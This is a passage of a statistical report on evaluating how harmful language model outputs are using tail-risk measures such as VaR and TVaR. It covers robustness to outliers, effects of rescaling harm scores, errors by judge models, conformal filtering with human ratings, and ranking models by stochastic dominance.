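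Dividing the influence function by $n$ gives the approximate effect of one additional output. The table uses the smooth distribution from the comparison of confidence bounds, with a mean of 0.10 and, at $\alpha = 0.95$, a VaR of 0.283 and a TVaR of 0.355. The evaluator already has 2,000 outputs and adds one more:

| Score of the extra output | Change in mean | Change in VaR | Change in TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
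| 0 | −0.00005 | −0.00004 | −0.00004 |
| 0.30 | +0.00010 | +0.00076 | +0.00013 |
| 0.60 | +0.00025 | +0.00076 | +0.0031 |
| 1.00 | +0.00045 | +0.00076 | +0.0071 |

Adding one output with the maximum score raises TVaR by 2%, and about 200 harmless outputs would be needed to cancel that increase. VaR rises by the same amount whether the new output scores 0.30 or 1.00, because all that matters is whether the score is above or below VaR. VaR isn't always less sensitive than TVaR, as the row for 0.30 shows, but its sensitivity has a limit.

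In *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) found the same contrast in bank data. Across 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, VaR was $8.9 million and TVaR was $9.3 million at the 99% level. By the formula above, a single additional loss of $20 million would raise TVaR by about 12%. Fitting a curve first does not necessarily reduce this sensitivity. Cont and colleagues show that if an analyst calculates TVaR from a fitted normal distribution, the effect of one extreme loss grows with the square of the loss.

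### Do coherence and robustness conflict?

Cont and colleagues conclude that coherence, the set of properties that made TVaR popular in finance, rules out robustness. By robustness they mean that a small change in the distribution of losses changes the distribution of the estimates only slightly, whatever the sample size. This is Frank Hampel's test, a standard one in statistics, under which two distributions are close if they differ only in a tiny share of outcomes, however extreme those outcomes are.

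Cont and colleagues consider every risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles. Such a measure is sub-additive only if the weights never fall as outcomes get worse. It is robust only if the weights are zero near both ends of the distribution, because otherwise a tiny share of extreme losses could move it by any amount. But weights that never fall as outcomes get worse and are zero at the worst outcomes must be zero everywhere, so no measure of this kind is both sub-additive and robust. Cont and colleagues would rather give up sub-additivity, because they think an unstable estimate is of little practical use even if the measure behind it is coherent.

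One reply is that Hampel's test is wrong for measuring risk. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, point out that even the mean fails it, which Cont and colleagues also acknowledge. Two distributions can be close in Hampel's sense and have very different tails, so a measure passes only if it largely ignores the tail, which a risk measure should not do. Krätschmer and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail test with an index that runs from zero, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for measures that pass Hampel's test. No convex risk measure, a class that includes all the coherent ones, can have an index above 1. TVaR and the mean both have an index of 1.

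Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, object that large losses are real events, not errors in the data, and add that insurers may well record large claims more accurately than small ones. They prefer to measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. TVaR is robust by that standard, because if the scores are off by an average of $e$, TVaR is off by at most $e/(1-\alpha)$.

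This reply is only partly convincing for harm scores. An insurer investigates a large claim before paying it, but often nobody reads the outputs that a classifier scored highest. Until somebody does, a score of 0.99 could reflect a serious harm or a classifier's mistake.

However, most harm scores have a maximum, and Cont and colleagues' result depends on which distributions are permitted. Their theorem says that an estimate is robust if the measure is continuous over those distributions, and TVaR is continuous over all distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescoring a share $\varepsilon$ of the outputs can change TVaR by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\alpha)$, so at $\alpha = 0.95$, rescoring one output in a thousand can change it by at most 0.02. The conflict is therefore much less serious for a classifier's raw scores than for financial losses, but it is just as serious if the evaluator converts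 the scores to a scale without an upper limit.

The argument from incentives is probably the strongest defence of TVaR. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, observe that earlier work compared VaR and TVaR on the same portfolio, but that firms choose portfolios that do well on whichever measure a regulator picks. The best portfolio under VaR concentrates all the severe losses in an event just rare enough not to affect the measured risk. If the event is slightly more likely than the firm's model predicted, VaR rises sharply. In their example, TVaR hardly changes after the same error.

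The same could happen to a language model. Suppose a developer reduces VaR at 0.95 to 0 but leaves 4.9% of outputs with the maximum score of 1. If real traffic contains a few more difficult prompts and that share rises to 5.1%, VaR goes from 0 to 1. TVaR rises only from 0.98 to 1, so it would have shown the problem before release.

Some developers already train on TVaR. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to improve the average reward of its worst responses to each prompt, with a second model assigning the rewards. It uses the minimisation form, changed to a maximisation because high rewards are good, and adjusts the threshold along with the model. The slope of the influence function also appears in the training rule. Below the threshold, an error in a response's reward changes that response's weight by the error divided by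 the size of the tail, which is twenty times the error for a 5% tail. TVaR is the safer of the two targets, but training on it makes the accuracy of the lowest rewards very important.

### Should an evaluator trim the outliers?

Cont and colleagues also propose a robust alternative, which is to average the quantiles from $\alpha$ up to a second level $\beta$ below 1 and ignore everything beyond:

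$$\frac{1}{\beta-\alpha}\int_\alpha^\beta Q(u)\,du$$

This keeps three of the four conditions for coherence. It gives up the fourth, sub-additivity, which matters less for harm scores than for bank capital. However, the formula is incomplete.

For Model B, averaging between the 0.90 and 0.95 quantile levels discards the output that scored 0.90 and gives 0.20. The result would be the same if the discarded output had scored 1.00. Model C, with two outputs at 0.55, gets 0.55. Its trimmed average is nearly three times as high as Model B's, although Model B produced the more harmful output. Trimming therefore discards the scores that an evaluator interested in rare and severe harm needs.

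A smaller trim doesn't avoid this. If $\beta$ is 0.9999, trimming removes only a hundredth of an output from a sample of 100, so the result is almost the same as TVaR. In a sample of 100,000, it removes the ten worst outputs, which are the rare harms the evaluator collected a large sample to find.

Trimming makes sense if the extreme scores are errors, for example when a toxicity classifier gives a high score to a news report that quotes a slur. But a fixed trim also removes real harms, which nobody can tell from errors by the score alone. A tail count of 50 or 100 is small enough for somebody to read the outputs, so it is better to correct individual mistakes by a rule written in advance, apply the rule to every model, and publish TVaR before and after the corrections. Reading only the high scores still introduces a bias, because the reviewer will catch harmless outputs that scored too high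 but miss harmful ones that scored too low. The review should therefore include a sample of outputs from below the tail.

### What happens if the scale is stretched?

The scale on which the scorer reports harm can matter as much as any single score. Let $g$ be an increasing function, meaning that it changes the numbers but keeps their order. Quantiles simply follow the change:

$$Q_{g(S)}(p) = g\big(Q_S(p)\big)$$

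Rescaling the harm scores with a strictly increasing function $g$ changes the score at the 95th percentile but not which output is there. So if Model A has a higher VaR than Model B on one scale, it has a higher VaR on every scale that keeps outputs in the same order. The ranking of models by average score is guaranteed to stay the same only if $g$ is a straight line, as in a change of units.

Suppose the tails of two models contain two outputs each. One model's scores are 0.90 and 0.90, and the other's are 0.80 and 0.99. Now convert them with $-\ln(1-s)$, a common way to spread out scores that are close to 1:

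| Tail scores | TVaR on the original scale | Converted scores | TVaR on the converted scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.30, 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.80, 0.99 | 0.895 | 1.61, 4.61 | 3.11 |

The order of the two averages reverses, although the outputs and their ranking by score are unchanged. On the converted scale, the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is as large as the step from 0 to 0.90, so the output at 0.99 dominates the average. The log-odds that Zhou used have a similar effect, with averages of 2.20 and 2.99.

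If each score were the probability that an output does harm, adding the original scores would give the expected number of harmful outputs, which is 1.80 in the first tail and 1.79 in the second. Adding the converted scores would be equivalent to multiplying the probabilities that each output does no harm. If the outputs are independent, that product is the chance that none of them does harm, which is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the first tail and 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 in the second. The expected number is more useful for most purposes, because two harmful outputs are worse than one. The converted scale suits cases where a single failure would be a catastrophe and a second would hardly make it worse.

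If both tails are sorted and one model has the higher score at every rank, that model has the higher TVaR on every increasing scale. If the tails cross, which model has the higher TVaR depends on the scale. The tails cross here because 0.99 is above 0.90 but 0.80 is below it.

A weaker check is enough if the evaluator is confident that steps near the top of the scale matter at least as much as equal steps lower down. If one model's TVaR is at least as high as another's at every level from $\alpha$ upwards, it stays at least as high on any scale that stretches the top. Models B and C tie at 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.9$, but Model B's TVaR is higher at every stricter level, so its tail is worse on every such scale.

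### The same reversal in published scores

Abhishek and colleagues report TVaR at 0.95 on both kinds of scale for the eleven models in their SHARP study. They combine four sub-scores into one harm score $H$ between 0 and 1, and then convert it to what they call cumulative log-risk:

$$L = -\ln(1-H+\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-6}$$

Their appendix also defines $L$ as the sum of the converted sub-scores. The two definitions are identical without the small constant $\varepsilon$, and with it they differ noticeably only when a sub-score is almost exactly 1. So this is nearly the same conversion as in the example, applied to the same responses. Two of the models change places:

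| | TVaR of H | TVaR of L |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.971 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.967 | 3.895 |

Gemini has the worse tail on the original scale and Qwen on the logarithmic one. If every response in Gemini's tail had scored 0.971, its TVaR on the log scale would have been 3.54. The same calculation for Qwen gives 3.41. The actual values are higher, by 0.33 for Gemini and 0.48 for Qwen. This suggests that Qwen's tail is more uneven, with some responses very close to the maximum, where the logarithm stretches the scale most.

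This reversal doesn't support any conclusion about the two models. The difference on the log scale is 0.028, which is well within sampling error. Its 95% bootstrap interval runs from −0.886 to 0.645, so either Gemini or Qwen could have the higher TVaR. Two other ways of combining the sub-scores also give Gemini the higher TVaR. This is the only reversal among the 55 pairs of models, though two pairs tie on the original scale to three decimal places. A change of scale is unlikely to reverse the order of two models whose tails are far apart.

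Ratios between models are much less stable than ranks. DeepSeek-Chat's tail is 3.4 times as bad as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the log scale, but only 1.3 times as bad on the original scale. Neither ratio means much unless someone can explain why its scale measures severity.

Abhishek and colleagues prefer the log scale because most models' tails score above 0.96 on the original scale, which makes them hard to tell apart. That is a real problem, but spreading the scores out doesn't show that the differences in harm are equally large. The log scale also depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. A sub-score of exactly 1 becomes 13.8 with their value, but would become 6.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. With about 45 responses in the tail, that change to one sub-score would shift TVaR by 0.15, five times the gap between Gemini and Qwen.

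### Are the steps between ratings equal?

Ratings from judge models raise the same issue even before they are converted. An ordinal rating gives only an order, so it shows that a 9 is worse than an 8 but not how much worse. An average also depends on the size of the gaps between ratings. In SHARP, the judges rate severity from 1 to 10, and Abhishek and colleagues convert a rating $x$ to $(x-1)/9$. They state in their appendix that this assumes equal intervals between adjacent ratings, so going from 1 to 2 adds as much harm as going from 9 to 10. They also code bias as 0 if absent, 0.5 if implicit and 1 if explicit.

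Elsewhere, the paper describes the harm scores as ordinal. This is hard to reconcile with its main statistic, which is an average of those scores, because an ordinal scale doesn't determine which of two averages is higher.

For example, take a judge that returns one of five grades, as the StrongREJECT judge does. One model's tail has two outputs with the second-highest grade. Another's has one with the middle grade and one with the highest. All three codings below keep the grades in order:

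| Values of the five grades | Two at the second-highest grade | One middle, one highest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With equal steps the models tie, and each of the other codings ranks a different model as worse. More judges or more outputs would not show which coding is right, because the disagreement is about how bad each grade is. Abhishek and colleagues make a similar choice when they combine different aspects of bias, and they say that their weights reflect stakeholders' preferences and are not empirical findings. The spacing of the ratings should also be presented as a judgment.

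An evaluator whose harm scores only rank outputs can still report VaR at several levels, or the share of outputs at or above each grade. Both remain valid whatever numbers are assigned to the grades, as long as the order is kept, but they lack the convenience of TVaR's single figure.

### What would justify a severity scale?

The best justification for a scoring scale is a natural unit that can be added up, such as money lost to a scam or days of illness caused by bad medical advice. The average of the tail is then an average loss, as it is for an insurer. Few harms from text have such a unit, and tracing an injury to one response is usually difficult.

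Calibrated probabilities are also suitable for averaging. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are harmful by some fixed definition. TVaR is then the expected share of harmful outputs in the tail, which doesn't measure how severe the harm is. It also requires calibration among the highest scores, where there is the least data.

The remaining option is to ask raters how many outputs at grade 3 would be as bad as one at grade 5. If the answer is ten, grade 5 should have ten times the value of grade 3. The evaluator can also use the answers to check whether averaging is reasonable. If one output at grade 5 is as bad as ten at grade 3, and one at grade 3 is as bad as four at grade 2, then one at grade 5 should be as bad as forty at grade 2. If raters reject that, or say that no number of rude replies is as bad as one usable set of instructions for a poison,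 then no set of values fits their judgements. The evaluator should then report the severe grades separately instead of averaging them with the milder ones.

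## What if the scorer is wrong about the worst outputs?

A sensible severity scale is of little use if the scorer puts the wrong outputs at the top. In an average over all outputs, some errors cancel because the scorer rates some outputs too high and others too low. Errors don't cancel this way in the tail, which contains only the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score high because it is harmful or because the scorer overrated it, so the tail tends to include overrated outputs and leave out underrated ones.

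Suppose every output of a model has a true severity of 0.30, but the scorer gives 0.50 to a tenth of them, 0.10 to another tenth and the correct 0.30 to the rest. The mean score is still 0.30, but TVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 0.50. In general, random errors that average zero at every level of true severity can raise TVaR but never lower it.

### False alarms

A false alarm is a harmless output with a high harm score. If harmful outputs are rare, even a very accurate scorer can fill much of the tail with false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs have a true severity of 0.90 and the rest have 0. The scorer is right about 98% of each kind, and when it is wrong it gives 0 to a harmful output or 0.90 to a harmless one. It gives 0.90 to 98 harmful outputs and 198 harmless ones, so two thirds of the high scores are false alarms. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the tail holds 500 outputs. The measured TVaR is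 296 × 0.90/500 = 0.53, but the true value is 100 × 0.90/500 = 0.18. The measured mean is also too high, but only by 0.018.

The problem gets worse as the model gets safer. If the developer removes 90 of the 100 harmful outputs, the scorer still produces about 200 false alarms. The true TVaR falls by 90%, to 0.018, but the measured TVaR falls by less than a third, to 0.38.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found this pattern in real scores. They tried several ways of making a language model less toxic and had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per method. Among continuations that scored above 0.75 on Perspective, the raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores suggested. After the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false alarms. For one model trained on heavily filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations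 that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A TVaR for that model would partly measure how often it mentioned gay people.

Judge models have the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests, sent both directly and with several kinds of jailbreak. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. They found 1,437 (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless, so most were false alarms. The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round. The raters counted an output as harmful even if it complied only partially or gave instructions that would not work.

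The researchers also tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where on average they did little better than chance. The judges would do much better on a full set of outputs, because most are obvious refusals, but TVaR depends on accuracy in the tail, which consists of outputs a scorer has already rated highly. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. So using a panel of judges, as SHARP does, isn't enough to protect against scoring errors.

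The 78% doesn't apply to ordinary prompts. Some of the attacks garble the prompt, and one makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output a judge rates most harmful. But heavy sampling produces false alarms even without an attack. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 10,000 harmless answers to a question will include at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues' finding that Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of questions is therefore very sensitive to the judge's false-alarm rate.

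A stricter threshold may not remove the false alarms, because some score near the maximum. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark gave an average score of 0.961 out of 1 to responses that agreed to help but offered nothing useful, despite instructions to treat such responses as harmless.

Other studies report better judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labelled 185 responses for unsafe compliance. Their agreement was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 outputs and found 186 harmful. The judge missed three of these. It flagged 226 outputs in total, of which 43 were harmless.

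However, both samples contained a large share of harmful outputs. The *SARSteer* judge flagged 43 of 314 harmless outputs, or 14%. If its error rates stayed the same in a population where 1% of outputs were harmful, 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Agreement on a balanced sample is therefore weak evidence that a judge is accurate in the tail of a mostly harmless model.

### Missed harms

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs have a true severity of 0.90 and the rest have 0.10. The scorer gives ten of the harmful outputs 0.05 and scores all the others correctly. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the measured tail contains forty outputs at 0.90 and ten at 0.10, so TVaR is 0.74 instead of 0.90.

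An evaluator who reads the whole measured tail will find forty harmful outputs and ten harmless ones, all correctly scored, but will not see the ten harmful outputs that the scorer missed. Even if the evaluator also reads 100 of the remaining 950 outputs, there is a one in three chance of finding none of those ten. The average human rating of a machine-selected tail is therefore only a lower bound on the true TVaR, because no group of 50 outputs can have a higher average than the worst 50.

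Some judges miss more harms than they falsely flag. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 subtle harms and raised about ten false alarms. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, but this divides the missed harms by all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones.

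Misses also cluster by subject, which matters more than their overall rate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. A tail chosen by such a judge could contain plenty of violent text and none of the bad financial advice, even if the advice did more damage.

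Few validation studies test the top of the scale. The judge in *MHSafeEval* (2026) rates harm in counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts checked 100 of them. The experts found 79% to 94% of the dialogues that the judge rated 2 or higher harmful, depending on whose verdicts are used. But they answered only yes or no, so the comparison can't show whether a dialogue rated 5 is worse than one rated 3, and TVaR depends on that distinction. If an evaluator plans to report TVaR, the people who validate the scorer should grade severity too.

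### Correcting the estimate with human ratings

A small number of human ratings can correct a large number of machine scores. The evaluator calculates a statistic from all the machine scores, has people rate a random subset, and uses the subset to estimate how far off the machine is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) does this for quantiles, and the idea carries over easily to the minimisation form of TVaR. With machine scores $m_i$ for $N$ outputs, and human ratings $h_j$ for $n$ further outputs that also have machine scores,

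$$\widehat{\mathrm{TVaR}}_\alpha = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m_i-\eta)^+ + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big((h_j-\eta)^+-(m_j-\eta)^+\Big)\right]\right\}$$

The first sum uses only the machine scores, and the second adds the average difference between the human and machine scores. At any fixed $\eta$, the corrected average is unbiased, however biased the machine scores are.

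In the false-alarm example, having people rate 500 more outputs would lower the estimate from 0.53 to about 0.18 on average. But those 500 would contain only about ten false alarms and five harmful outputs, so the standard error would be about 0.12. Using the 500 human ratings alone would give a smaller standard error, 0.08. To keep the machine scores from increasing the standard error, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies them by an adjustable weight. The best weight here is about a third, which gives a standard error of 0.07.

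It is more efficient to rate a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and then reweight, as Welbl and colleagues did. With 150 ratings for the 296 outputs at 0.90 and 350 for the other 9,704, uncertainty about the false alarms contributes a standard error of only 0.014. Missed harms remain a problem because there are only two among the 9,704, and a sample of 350 will probably contain neither. If it does contain one, reweighting counts that output as about 28 outputs and raises TVaR by 0.05.

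### Choosing a filter instead of correcting a score

Chen and colleagues, whose confidence bounds for TVaR were discussed earlier, use human ratings differently. They leave the machine's errors uncorrected and choose how strictly to filter by its scores, so that the TVaR of human ratings stays below a target for the responses that users see. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw prompts from the population that the system will serve, and sample several candidate responses to each.
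2. Give every candidate a machine score and a human rating.
3. For a cut-off $c$, keep the candidates with machine scores below $c$ and record the worst human rating among them. If no candidate is left, the system declines to answer, which counts as 0.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the TVaR of these worst ratings across prompts.
5. Raise $c$ from the bottom of the scale, and use the loosest cut-off reached before the bound exceeds the target.

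For example, suppose a prompt has four candidates with machine scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.70, and people rate them 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.90:

| Cut-off | Machine scores of the kept candidates | Worst human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | all four | 0.90 |

The machine underrated the harm in the second candidate, but the candidate's human rating of 0.60 counts at every cut-off above 0.20. If many prompts have a candidate like this, the bound reaches the target at a low cut-off, which makes the filter strict. Overrating a harmless candidate doesn't make the filter less safe, but it can keep a good answer from the user.

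Because the bound applies to the worst kept candidate, the system can show any candidate it keeps. The worst rating among the kept candidates never falls as the cut-off rises, so the true TVaR crosses the target at a single point. The chosen cut-off can be too loose only if the confidence bound at that point is too low, which happens at most 5% of the time for a valid 95% bound. The evaluator can therefore try hundreds of cut-offs without correcting for multiple comparisons.

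The guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability over the draw of calibration prompts, the TVaR of human ratings in deployment is at or below the target. It requires independent prompts from the deployment population and a machine scorer trained on other data, but the machine scores don't have to resemble the human ratings. The guarantee holds for finite samples only in the versions with DKW or Berk–Jones bounds. The theorem for the main method holds only in the limit of many prompts, although the paper's introduction claims a finite-sample guarantee.

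### How well did the filter work, and at what cost?

In the experiment, Chen and colleagues reduced the 40 Llama 2 responses per prompt to at most 32 by removing poor and near-duplicate ones. They used scores from the original Detoxify classifier in place of human ratings. The machine scorer was a copy of Detoxify retrained on only the most and least toxic comments in a public dataset. Scores from three versions of this copy had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the simulated human scores. The simulated human scores had a heavier tail than the machine scores, so a TVaR calculated from the machine scores would probably have been too low.

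The filters met their targets, from 0.15 to 0.35, even with the weakest scorer, which is good evidence that the procedure works with a poor scorer. It is weaker evidence about how the procedure would work with human ratings, because both scorers come from the same classifier, and human ratings may differ from Detoxify's scores in ways that a retrained copy's scores do not. Human ratings would also be expensive, since the calibration used 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each, which would require up to 192,000 ratings.

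The filter also makes the system slower. In deployment, it samples responses until one has a machine score below the cut-off, so the average number of samples per prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\Pr(m < c \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose that 90% of responses pass the filter for nine prompts in ten, but only 5% pass for the tenth. The system then draws an average of 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 samples per prompt, and the difficult tenth of prompts accounts for two of the three. If the system stops after five attempts, the average falls to about 1.5, but it refuses 7.7% of all prompts. In the experiment, the number of samples per prompt fell as the machine scorer's correlation with the simulated human scores rose, because the cut-off can be less strict when the scorer is better.

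The system should make no more attempts per prompt than the number of candidates per prompt in the calibration. The calibration counts a prompt as 0 if none of its candidates passes, so the bound doesn't cover a response that the system finds after more attempts.

*Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for factual errors that needs no human ratings. It keeps the answers that agree most with other answers to the same question. One version sets the strictness so that, in a new batch, the TVaR of the dropped answers is likely to exceed that of the kept answers by a chosen margin. The guarantee only compares the two groups, so the kept answers could still be bad. In the experiments, severity is the distance from a reference answer according to an automatic text-similarity measure, which is another scorer that can be wrong.

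### When the prompts keep changing

A fixed cut-off loses its guarantee if users start sending different prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, therefore adjust the cut-off after every round, where one round is one prompt. Let $R_t$ be the worst human rating among the responses kept in round $t$. The method calculates the penalty from the minimisation form of TVaR and moves the cut-off against it:

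$$\ell_t = \eta_t + \frac{(R_t-\eta_t)^+}{1-\alpha}, \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t - \gamma\,(\ell_t - \text{target})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose the threshold $\eta_t$ is 0.05, with the paper's settings of $\alpha = 0.85$, a target of 0.10 and $\gamma = 0.05$. After a harmless round, the penalty is 0.05 and the cut-off rises by 0.0025. After a round with a rating of 0.80, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.75/0.15 = 5.05 and the cut-off falls by about 0.25. The cut-off then takes 99 harmless rounds to return to where it was.

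The method also updates $\eta_t$ every round. It chooses the value that would have minimised the total penalty so far, with a pull towards the middle of the scale that has less effect over time. A poor threshold would make the filter too strict. At $\eta_t = 0.5$, for example, even a harmless round has a penalty of 0.5, so the cut-off would keep tightening unnecessarily.

Chen and colleagues prove that the TVaR of the ratings over $T$ rounds is at most the target plus a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. This holds for any sequence of prompts, including one that an adversary picks in response to the filter. But the constant is so large that, at $\alpha = 0.85$, the bound is still about 0.16 above the target after 10,000 rounds and comes within 0.01 of it only after more than two million. The bound also applies only to the whole sequence, so TVaR can exceed it during one week of a year that meets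 it overall.

The toxicity experiment used Llama 3.2-3B, prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and the same kind of simulated human scores. The mix of responses stayed the same in one setting, became steadily more toxic in another, and in a third also jumped up and down. In all three, TVaR settled close to the target of 0.10, with larger fluctuations when the mix changed. For comparison, Chen and colleagues used their 2025 method to set a fixed cut-off from the first 1,000 samples. This cut-off kept TVaR well below the target, so it blocked more than it needed to. Adjusting the filter avoided this excess caution, but the experiment doesn't show that it prevents harm a fixed cut-off would let through.

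The online method's main practical weakness is its need for a human rating in every round. In the experiment, Detoxify replaced the human raters and scored responses instantly, but no service can have people rate the responses to each prompt before it answers the next one. A developer could update the filter using ratings from a random sample of traffic, but the proof would then cover only the sampled rounds.

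### Harms that raters miss too

All these methods treat human ratings as the truth, but the raters often disagree. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, and Welbl and colleagues' raters agreed less, with 0.49 on a similar scale.

Averaging several raters reduces random disagreement but can also hide a real harm. Suppose a response recommends a lethal drug dose, and only one rater in ten recognises the danger. If that rater scores the response 1 and the rest score it 0, the average is 0.1 and the response stays out of the tail. Taking the highest of the ten ratings would catch it, but would also let in every rater's false alarms. For harms that take expertise to recognise, a few ratings from pharmacists or other relevant experts are more useful than many from the public.

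Even experts who read a response carefully cannot see some harms, such as a security flaw in a long program or false information that matters only because of who the user is. People would give these responses low harm ratings, and neither the corrected estimate nor the filters would detect the problem. To find these harms, an evaluator has to run the code or check what users did with the answer.

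## Does TVaR rank language models differently from the average?

TVaR needs more outputs than the mean, depends more on the scoring scale and is more sensitive to the scorer's mistakes, so it is worth using only if it provides information the mean does not. The obvious test is whether the two statistics rank models differently. In the best published comparison, which covers eleven models, the two rankings are almost identical. TVaR does add information there, but mostly about how a model's harm is spread over its outputs rather than which model is safer.

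### Better at every tail level

Nitsure and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, avoid choosing a single tail level. They ask whether one model beats another at all of them, an idea from economics called stochastic dominance. Restated for harm scores, where lower is better, Model A dominates Model B if

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{first order:} && Q_A(p) \le Q_B(p) \ \text{ for every } p\\
&\text{second order:} && \mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(A) \le \mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(B) \ \text{ for every } \alpha
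\end{aligned}
$$

Anyone who prefers less harm to more would choose a model that has first-order dominance over another. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve, but it only determines the choice for risk-averse people, meaning those who would rather have ten outputs with harm scores of 0.1 than nine at 0 and one at 1.

Models A and B from the start of this report both have a mean of 0.10. Neither dominates the other in the first order, because A has higher quantiles between the 50% and 90% levels and B has higher quantiles above 90%. But A dominates B in the second order. A's worst output scores 0.15, while B's scores 0.90. A's worst five outputs add up to 0.75, while B's add up to 1.25. The totals are equal for the worst ten outputs or more.

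At $\alpha = 0$, the tail is the whole distribution, so TVaR equals the mean. Exact second-order dominance can therefore break a tie between two means, as it does here, but cannot reverse a ranking by mean.

Exact dominance is rare in practice, since a single level at which the order reverses is enough to rule it out. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far a pair is from dominance. With $t$ for the size of the tail and $d_t$ for the difference between the two TVaRs, their measure for harm scores is

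$$V_{AB} = \frac{\int_0^1 t^2\,(d_t)_+^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 t^2\,d_t^2\,dt}, \qquad d_t = \mathrm{TVaR}_{1-t}(A)-\mathrm{TVaR}_{1-t}(B)$$

where $(d_t)_+$ is $d_t$ if A has the higher TVaR and zero otherwise. $V_{AB}$ is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. They average this ratio over all of a model's rivals, use the bootstrap to test each difference between two models' averages, and rank the models by the number of tests they win. They also apply the Bonferroni correction.

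The factor $t^2$ gives wide tails most of the weight. If two models' TVaRs differed by the same amount for every tail size, tails of 5% or less would contribute only 0.0125% of the total, and tails larger than 50% would contribute 87.5%. A ranking by this measure therefore depends mainly on averages over very wide tails, which are close to the mean, and is quite different from a ranking by TVaR at 0.95.

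The first-order version of the measure squares the differences between quantiles instead. For A and B it is 0.12, which is close to dominance by A, because when squared, one gap of 0.75 at the top outweighs many gaps of 0.10 lower down. So even the first-order version is very sensitive to a few severe outputs.

### Twelve models that follow instructions

The first experiment of Nitsure and colleagues concerns quality, not harm. Twelve open models, all from 2023 or earlier, had each answered 5,000 instructions, and eight automatic metrics compared the answers with reference answers. To get one number per answer, the researchers combined the metrics:

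$$R = \exp\left(\sum_i \lambda_i \ln F_i(m_i)\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the answer's score on metric $i$, $F_i(m_i)$ is the share of all twelve models' answers that score no higher, and the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. With equal weights, an answer at the 90th percentile on one metric and the 10th on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30, so a good result on one metric doesn't fully make up for a bad one.

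Percentiles depend only on order, so $R$ no longer depends on the scoring scale, but it also no longer measures severity. If the worst answers all became far worse, their percentiles would stay the same. Adding a thirteenth model would also change the scores of the other twelve.

Flan-T5, an older Google model, ranked sixth by mean win rate, which leaderboards such as HELM use, but eleventh by first-order dominance and twelfth by second-order dominance. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that win rates are a risky way to rank models because they don't measure how bad the failures are.

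Models A and B show why that can happen. If we draw one output from each at random, B's is less harmful 45% of the time, more harmful 10% of the time, and equally harmful the rest of the time. B wins this comparison, even though the means are equal and A dominates B in the second order, because a win counts the same whether the margin is 0.10 or 0.75.

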